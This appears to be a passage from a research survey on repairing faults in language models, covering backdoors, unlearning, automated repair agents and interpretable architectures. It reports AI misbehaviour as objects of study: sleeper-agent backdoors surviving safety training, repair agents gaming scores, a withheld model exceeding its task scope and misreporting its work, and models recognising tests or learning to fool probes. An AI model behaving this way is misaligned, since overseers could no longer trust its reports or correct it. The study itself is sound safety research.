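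The flattery formula shows how this can happen. Let F now be the tendency to misbehave and t the similarity between a prompt and the trigger, with t = 1 for the trigger itself. A tester finds a prompt with t = 0.7, where F = 10 × 0.2 = 2. The derivative of F is 0.2 with respect to w and −10 with respect to b, so a gradient step that lowers F moves b fifty times as far as w. With a step size of 0.02, b rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while w falls from 10 to 9.996. The tester's prompt now gets a good answer and its gradient is zero from then on, but the trigger still gives F ≈ 3.

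Later results were more encouraging. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when a prompt described events from after their training data ended. This trigger is less artificial than a stated year, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoors in the fairly small models they tested. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that linear classifiers on the activations could predict very accurately when the original sleeper models, whose backdoors had survived safety training, were about to misbehave. However, developers had planted those backdoors deliberately, and a fault that arises by accident may not be as easy to detect from the activations.

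### Unlearning and its durability

Unlearning applies further training to knowledge, such as private addresses or dangerous technical information. A simple version minimises

−L_forget + αL_keep

where L_forget is the loss on the text to forget, L_keep is the loss on ordinary text and α is a positive constant. The first term rewards the model for predicting the unwanted text badly. Since −log p grows without limit as p approaches 0, this term alone can ruin the model. Developers therefore usually include the second term and make small changes to the weights.

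A model can satisfy this objective by keeping the knowledge but no longer expressing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts and asking about others that were independent of them. For information learned in pretraining, this brought back 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The retraining data did not contain the answers, so they must still have been in the weights. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare edits to different parts of a model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

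Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these values lie 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved every weight by 0.01. About nine weights in ten then round to the same value as before unlearning, and the rest move by a full 0.1. Rounding may therefore undo much of a repair made of many small adjustments. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, with unlearning methods that also protect general performance, models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

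Making larger changes to the weights is not enough to make unlearning last, since random noise can move a model as far as an unlearning edit does and leave most of its knowledge intact. The methods with the most durable reported results in 2025 rebuilt much of the network or prepared for later removal of knowledge during the original training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods after training, and their other abilities did not suffer. The models could still use the information if a prompt supplied it. Filtering also requires a new training run, so it prevents a fault rather than repairing one.

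*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a repair. Its method, UNDO, unlearns first, then partly scrambles the weights and trains the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. This training is unlikely to pass on knowledge that the unlearned model holds but does not express. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation, which is still a lot for removing a few facts.

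*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a third approach, in which only certain weights can learn from chosen data during pretraining, so that developers can later delete those weights. The model needed seven times as many steps to relearn the removed material as one treated with a common fine-tuning method. This approach, too, works only if developers decide in advance what they may want to remove.

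### Automated repair of ten known faults

If a benchmark already measures a fault, an AI agent can repeatedly propose a fix, train the model and test the result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an early agent of this kind, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a much larger study, in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reduced all ten of the faults they worked on.

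| Fault | What the model does | Model repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it represents as false | Gemma-2-2B |
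| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Meets the measured goal but not the user's real one | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

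Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

Each repair was scored on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if one benchmark is neglected. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is only 43%. This choice seems to matter, since training against a single benchmark did not produce a repair that carried over to other tests.

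The agents tended to settle on one kind of training for each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with an edit to the activation direction that controls refusals. They began with supervised fine-tuning for jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, then switched to preference optimisation when it did better. Across all the faults, 74% of the methods trained the model on its own output. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

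To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches serious damage but can miss moderate damage. For example, with 500 questions and an accuracy near 60%, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a model could lose 8 points and still pass. The tests also don't cover most other abilities, including coding.

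The repairs generalized fairly well. For every fault, the model repaired with the top method did better than the original on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases reduced the fault in simulated conversations of up to five turns. However, the researchers did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would often undergo next.

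The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing results.

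The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 2 points, the top scorer would typically appear about 5 points better than it was. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 65 points, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. The researchers think agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

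A later review found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents did not try hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that do.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had to improve all ten behaviours together, because repairing one fault can worsen another. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised against the same audit that measured the result.

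### When a developer withholds the model

Outside such experiments, developers often do not know what caused a fault or whether training has removed it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in successive models, and tentatively attributed this to changes in its training environments. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

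A developer can also withhold a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company's testing had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes exceeded the scope of its task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done.

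The fault may have been tied to an improvement in the new model, which was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI struggled to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may also reward it for getting past restrictions, unless the examples distinguish the two. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and continue refining the underlying model.

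OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The card, as thezvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the last version released before it, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of those that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

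That recognition makes any repair harder to verify, and it can make a model behave either better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing successive versions.

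## Whether systems built another way would be easier to inspect and correct

Researchers still can't read most of the weights in a large network, and a repair that changes the answer "Bonn" may leave the old fact in the network. Some people blame the way developers build networks and look for a replacement. People have argued for years about whether to do this, mostly in online essays about the dangers of advanced AI. More recently, some researchers have built and tested alternatives.

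### The case against gradient-trained networks

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that engineers know a lot about the process that grows a network, such as which changes to the training code produce more capable models. But engineers know very little about the "tiny inscrutable numbers" that come out of it, and may go six months without looking at one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle, and they don't claim that this lack of understanding is permanent.

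*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) gives a reason to expect the gap to last. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human insight, a pattern researchers call the bitter lesson. The fastest way to build more powerful systems therefore teaches researchers little about how those systems work.

A related argument comes from computer security, where programmers who need a secure program restrict how they write it from the start, because proving anything about an arbitrary finished program can be extremely hard. The Collatz procedure, for example, takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 7, repeating this reaches 1 after 16 steps. The program takes only a few lines, but nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1. On this view, developers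 should use methods that never produce programs this hard to analyze, instead of training a network with 175 billion parameters and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

But the Collatz program is short, handwritten and completely readable, so it also shows that readable parts don't guarantee predictable behaviour. A useful restriction would have to exclude programs like it and still allow a system to learn a language, and nobody has found one that does both.

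### Whether a network is a white box

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose took the opposite side in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change everything inside them. If people had the same access to a human brain, they argue, optimisation algorithms could calculate which synapses to change to produce a desired behaviour. Without that access, parents rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which work fairly well but unreliably.

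Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is very different from understanding what happens in them, and that interpretability research is slow. He also expects such research to show people how to make AI more capable before it shows them how to make it safe. Pope replied in a comment under the post that the argument Soares was answering is about white-box optimisation and has almost nothing to do with interpretability. He says white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box methods do, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

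Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggests dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" and agreeing on two facts. The first is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably outputs "apple" and not "banana", whereas an aircraft's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. The second is that anyone with a language model's weights can view every weight and activation and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

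These two facts are compatible because understanding a system is different from changing it. A large network is hard to understand but easy to adjust, the opposite of a thermostat with a broken dial. Pope is right that repairing a fault doesn't require explaining it, as the automated repairs of sycophancy showed, but it does require examples that bring out the fault.

Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan, because it could reuse that circuitry to improve performance. Their argument depends on the plan having a noticeable effect on the training loss. Backdoors can survive safety training when the training examples never contain their trigger, and training may put little pressure on a network with spare capacity to reuse a few idle weights.

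Byrnes also objects that the essay's evidence comes from current language models. He expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains, which change their own connections while they think. If such a system reads a newspaper, its weights are no longer the ones developers tested. Developers could include some of this learning in their tests, but they would still have to predict what the system will learn later. At least in this respect, the best-known alternative to current networks would be harder to correct.

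### Whether the difficulty comes from the subject matter

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that language models are hard to understand because they have to represent nearly everything people write about, not because they are built from matrices. Any model that predicted text equally well would therefore also be hard to understand. 1a3orn adds that general intelligence may well require huge numbers of simple connected units. Animals became smarter by having more neurons, and simple neural networks quickly overtook specialised programs that took people many years to write.

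If so, the realistic alternatives are other connectionist systems, and 1a3orn thinks these would be harder to inspect and correct. Spiking neurons fire at different times, so an investigator would have to untangle events with no common clock. In an analogue device, even reading the strength of one connection could be a major task. A digital network computes its layers in a fixed order, and anyone can copy it exactly. 1a3orn claims only that current networks are the most readable known way to build general intelligence, not that they are as readable as possible.

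The essay also cites early fact edits, such as one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, as signs that networks can already be partly understood. This is weak evidence, because later experiments showed that an edit can succeed in layers that don't seem to hold the fact.

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) challenges the idea that older kinds of model are more readable than neural networks. Its example is a causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram looks clear because its boxes have English labels, but the calculations don't use the labels. If random strings replaced them, the model would make the same predictions, but an investigator would have to work out what each box stands for, as with the neurons of a network.

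A comment under Wentworth's essay objects that size matters. A method with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to understand than one with 5,000, but neither is easy to understand if one has a trillion and the other a quadrillion. The sprinkler model needs only 11 probabilities if every variable has two values, so somebody could recover its labels by comparing it with the weather, but it also does very little.

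In 2025, Byrnes considered whether advanced AI had to be inscrutable by asking whether its human-written source code would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black". If so, people would have to write down an enormous number of them. Cyc, a long-running project to encode common sense as logical rules, took this approach and never produced general intelligence. If the system learns such facts instead, its source code may be simple and readable, but language models are hard to inspect even though the code that trains them is also simple and readable.

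One possible middle course is a learning algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format, so that somebody could look up the entry for the German parliament even among a billion others. Another is to leave the system's knowledge unreadable but keep its goals in a separate, readable part. This would help more with correcting a tendency to flatter than with correcting a factual error, such as placing the parliament in Bonn.

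Such designs have to stay readable as they learn more. A logical system flexible enough to learn any program could learn to imitate a neural network, and might do so if that improved its predictions. Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes this worry.

The table shows what each of the main claims is about and what it compares networks with.

| Claim | About | Compared with |
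| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can explain most of a model's answers | Reading | Software and aircraft, which do different jobs |
| Gradient methods can compute a change to every weight | Changing | Human brains |
| Matrix operations are the most readable connectionist option | Reading | Brains and analogue devices |
| An equally capable logical model would be just as opaque | Reading | A system nobody has built |
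| A better design would let its builders understand it | Both | A system nobody has built |

Nobody can directly test the last two claims yet, but smaller experiments can test part of 1a3orn's argument by checking whether two systems that do the same job equally well can differ in how readable they are.

### Learned discrete programs

One alternative is a system that learns a program made of discrete steps. In 2015, Lake and colleagues described a system that represents each handwritten character as a short program that draws it stroke by stroke. People can read these programs because the designers chose strokes as the building blocks. Nobody has a similar list of building blocks for everything in written language.

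Discrete programs are also harder to train, because changing one instruction can turn a right answer into a wrong one with nothing in between. Suppose a program is a table of 25 entries, each with five possible values. There are 100 ways to change a single entry, and a simple search has to test each one. With a billion entries, it would test four billion changes before choosing a single step. Training a network avoids this search because one backward pass computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Better search methods exist for programs, but they have no general equivalent of the backward pass.

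Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, studied what such programs look like to an investigator. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads one symbol at a time and uses a table to look up what to do next, given the symbol and its current state. The experiments used a simpler machine, a deterministic finite automaton, which only reads the symbols from left to right and changes state.

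In their main example, the machine reads a string made either of A's and B's or of 0's and 1's, and has to accept the string if it contains an A or a 0. Its five states are a starting state, an accept state, a reject state and two spare states, s₁ and s₂. With five symbols, including a blank, the table has 25 entries. The researchers compared 38,019 different machines that all gave the right answer on a set of test strings.

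Some of these machines are much better organised than others. In one, accepted strings pass only through s₁ and rejected strings only through s₂, so each spare state has a clear meaning. In another, the accepted string BBA passes through both, and neither state alone indicates the answer. Snikkers and colleagues call the first machine path-separable.

To detect this structure, the researchers made the machines smooth. They replaced each table entry with a probability distribution, as if the machine sometimes misread its own instructions. If w lists all these probabilities, the loss is

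H(w) = average over inputs x of (1 − p(correct answer | x, w))²

A correct machine that never misreads has a loss of zero. If one misreading with probability ε always causes a wrong answer on some input, the loss on that input is ε². If the answer is wrong only after two independent misreadings, with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the loss is (ε₁ε₂)². The second derivatives of (ε₁ε₂)² are all zero at the original machine, so the Hessian does not show that the answer depends on the two readings together.

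The method therefore samples many noisy machines near the original, favouring those with a low loss. It then makes input x slightly more common in the loss and measures how the sampled behaviour of one table entry C responds. This response is the susceptibility of the entry to that input:

χ(x, C) = (1/β) · d/dε E[φ_C], at ε = 0

ε is now the extra weight on x, φ_C measures the loss when only entry C's next state varies, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. The response is the negative of a covariance, so it is closely related to the loss kernel and the Bayesian influence function.

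The structure is visible in a matrix of the susceptibilities with a row for each input and a column for each table entry. Snikkers and colleagues prove that if a machine is path-separable, the block pairing accepted inputs with reject-side entries and the block pairing rejected inputs with accept-side entries each have rank at most 2. Every row of such a block is therefore a combination of just two patterns. Intuitively, an accepted input uses the reject side's entries only if an error sends it there, so different accepted inputs provide little distinct information about those entries.

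The converse also held in the experiments, where every machine in the set whose matrix had such low-rank blocks was path-separable. The researchers also prove that if swapping symbols and states leaves a machine unchanged, the matching swap of rows and columns leaves its susceptibility matrix unchanged.

These results suggest that discreteness alone doesn't make a program readable. Thousands of tiny programs gave the same answers but were organised differently, and the researchers had to add smoothness to apply this method. The results also count against the idea that subject matter alone determines how hard a system is to understand, because all the machines had the same task. However, the machines were small enough for the researchers to know their structure already, and the researchers didn't train a large discrete program or repair a faulty one.

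### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Another approach keeps gradient training but forces most of the network's weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models this way. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron that would normally read 2,000 numbers from the residual stream would read about two.

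The researchers tested the models on simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text.

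The part of the model that closes strings is small enough to explain in full. One neuron in an early MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. This part can do the task on its own, and the model fails without it.

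Understanding another circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. One model determines how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the text. In a simplified version, two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give only 0.01, which may be too weak to trigger the right answer. The researchers confirmed that this dilution could make the model answer incorrectly. A developer could use such explanations to find errors that no user has reported yet.

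The 16-fold difference is the best evidence here against the strongest version of 1a3orn's argument. The dense and sparse models learned from similar text and predicted it about equally well, but the sparse models' circuits were much smaller. Still, the researchers chose simple tasks with two possible answers, and a small circuit for closing strings doesn't show that a circuit for flattery would be small too.

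The method also produces a much less capable model for a given amount of computation. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimates that training with useful sparsity is 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. It describes a general dilemma in training for interpretability, where weak pressure towards simplicity leaves the model almost as messy as before and strong pressure severely reduces its capability. Larger sparse models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

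They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two sets of activations. This could avoid replacing the dense model, but the results were preliminary. As with the substitute networks used in attribution graphs, an explanation of the sparse model may not hold for the dense one.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where a network stores what it learns, rather than trying to make the weights readable. Developers label some training examples, such as all text about a dangerous subject. When the network trains on those examples, the method blocks the gradient from reaching most of the weights, so only a chosen group learns from them. Deleting that group later should remove the knowledge.

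To see why this helps, suppose a model outputs a + b, where the weights a and b both start at 0, and the correct output on the dangerous subject is 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights to ½, so deleting b leaves half of what the model learned. If the method blocks the gradient to a on these examples, a stays at 0 and b reaches 1, so deleting b removes everything the model learned from them.

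The method can also tolerate some missing labels. Once b has reached 1, an unlabelled example on the same subject produces no error, so a stays at 0. In practice, labelled and unlabelled examples arrive together. If 80% of the examples on the subject have labels, a moves a fifth as far as b, and training with small steps ends at about a = 0.17 and b = 0.83. Deleting b leaves a sixth of the learned output, even though a fifth of the examples had no label. Real networks have many more ways to share knowledge between weights, but the same effect may explain some of the method's tolerance for labelling errors.

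*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a later version of gradient routing, which was used to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, this version balanced removing the target knowledge against keeping the rest better than either filtering the training data or an earlier form of gradient routing did.

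Gradient routing reduces trainability much less than extreme sparsity does, because the network still uses ordinary layers and dense matrices. However, it reserves some weights for the chosen subject, and training examples about that subject no longer improve the rest of the network. Removing the subject may also remove useful knowledge that overlaps with it. The Wikipedia model had 254 million weights, so the test provides little evidence about the largest models.

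The method is also a poor fit for most errors that developers discover after training, because they have to choose what to separate beforehand. They would not have reserved a group of weights for a single fact such as the seat of the German parliament. The method suits broad subjects that developers already expect to remove, or to withhold from some users.

### Choosing what each example teaches

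Goodfire, the company whose researchers developed the VPD method for splitting up weights, proposes to inspect and correct a model's learning while it happens. The company argues for this plan, which it calls intentional design, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, change the data and try again. Goodfire instead wants to examine what each example would teach the model and then choose which of those lessons the model learns.

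The essay's example is a text in which a model solves mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach the model both habits. To separate them, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ its direction and g the gradient in the residual stream, the feature's share of the update is

average over tokens of fᵢ(dᵢ · g)

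An investigator can see that training on the text would strengthen features for mathematics, pirate speech, encouraging language and sentences beginning with "So". Somebody could ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training method would use the features' labels to exclude pirate speech from what the model learns. In a more ambitious version, another language model would follow written principles to decide what to keep from each example.

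Goodfire says that removing a feature's direction from the gradient eventually fails to keep the feature out, because the model learns another way to express the same thing. Suppose the score for pirate words depends on the direction 0.8v + 0.6u, where v is the labelled pirate feature, u is perpendicular to it, and both have length 1. Removing v from the gradient leaves 0.6u, which still raises the score at 36% of the original rate. The model still learns to talk like a pirate, but more slowly and along a direction without a pirate label.

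Goodfire's main principle is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent. It says that some algorithms can select what a model learns without the model working around them, and it names gradient routing among its inspirations. In its work on hallucinations, which it describes more specifically, a probe detects invented claims and supplies a reward for reinforcement learning. Training directly against a probe can teach a model to fool it, so Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The company reports that this reduced hallucinations through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

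This is an encouraging result on a real fault, but it was reported by the company itself, and using a frozen probe as a reward is much simpler than choosing what a model should learn from every example. Goodfire says its techniques can so far shape relatively simple behaviours, mostly by selecting or removing what a model learns, speeding up generalisation and rewiring small circuits. Shaping complex behaviour remains a long-term goal. Its methods also need to keep working as the meanings of the model's parts change during training, and to handle the long sequences of actions in reinforcement learning.

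Of these approaches, intentional design reduces trainability the least, because it keeps the ordinary network and backpropagation. However, interpreting each update takes extra computation, and the method would miss anything the network learns that the autoencoder's features don't represent.

Using interpretability tools during training can also make them less reliable as tests afterwards, since training may select for faults that the tools miss. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help if the two sets missed different faults. But if both looked for features as single directions in activation space, both could miss a fault that takes another form.
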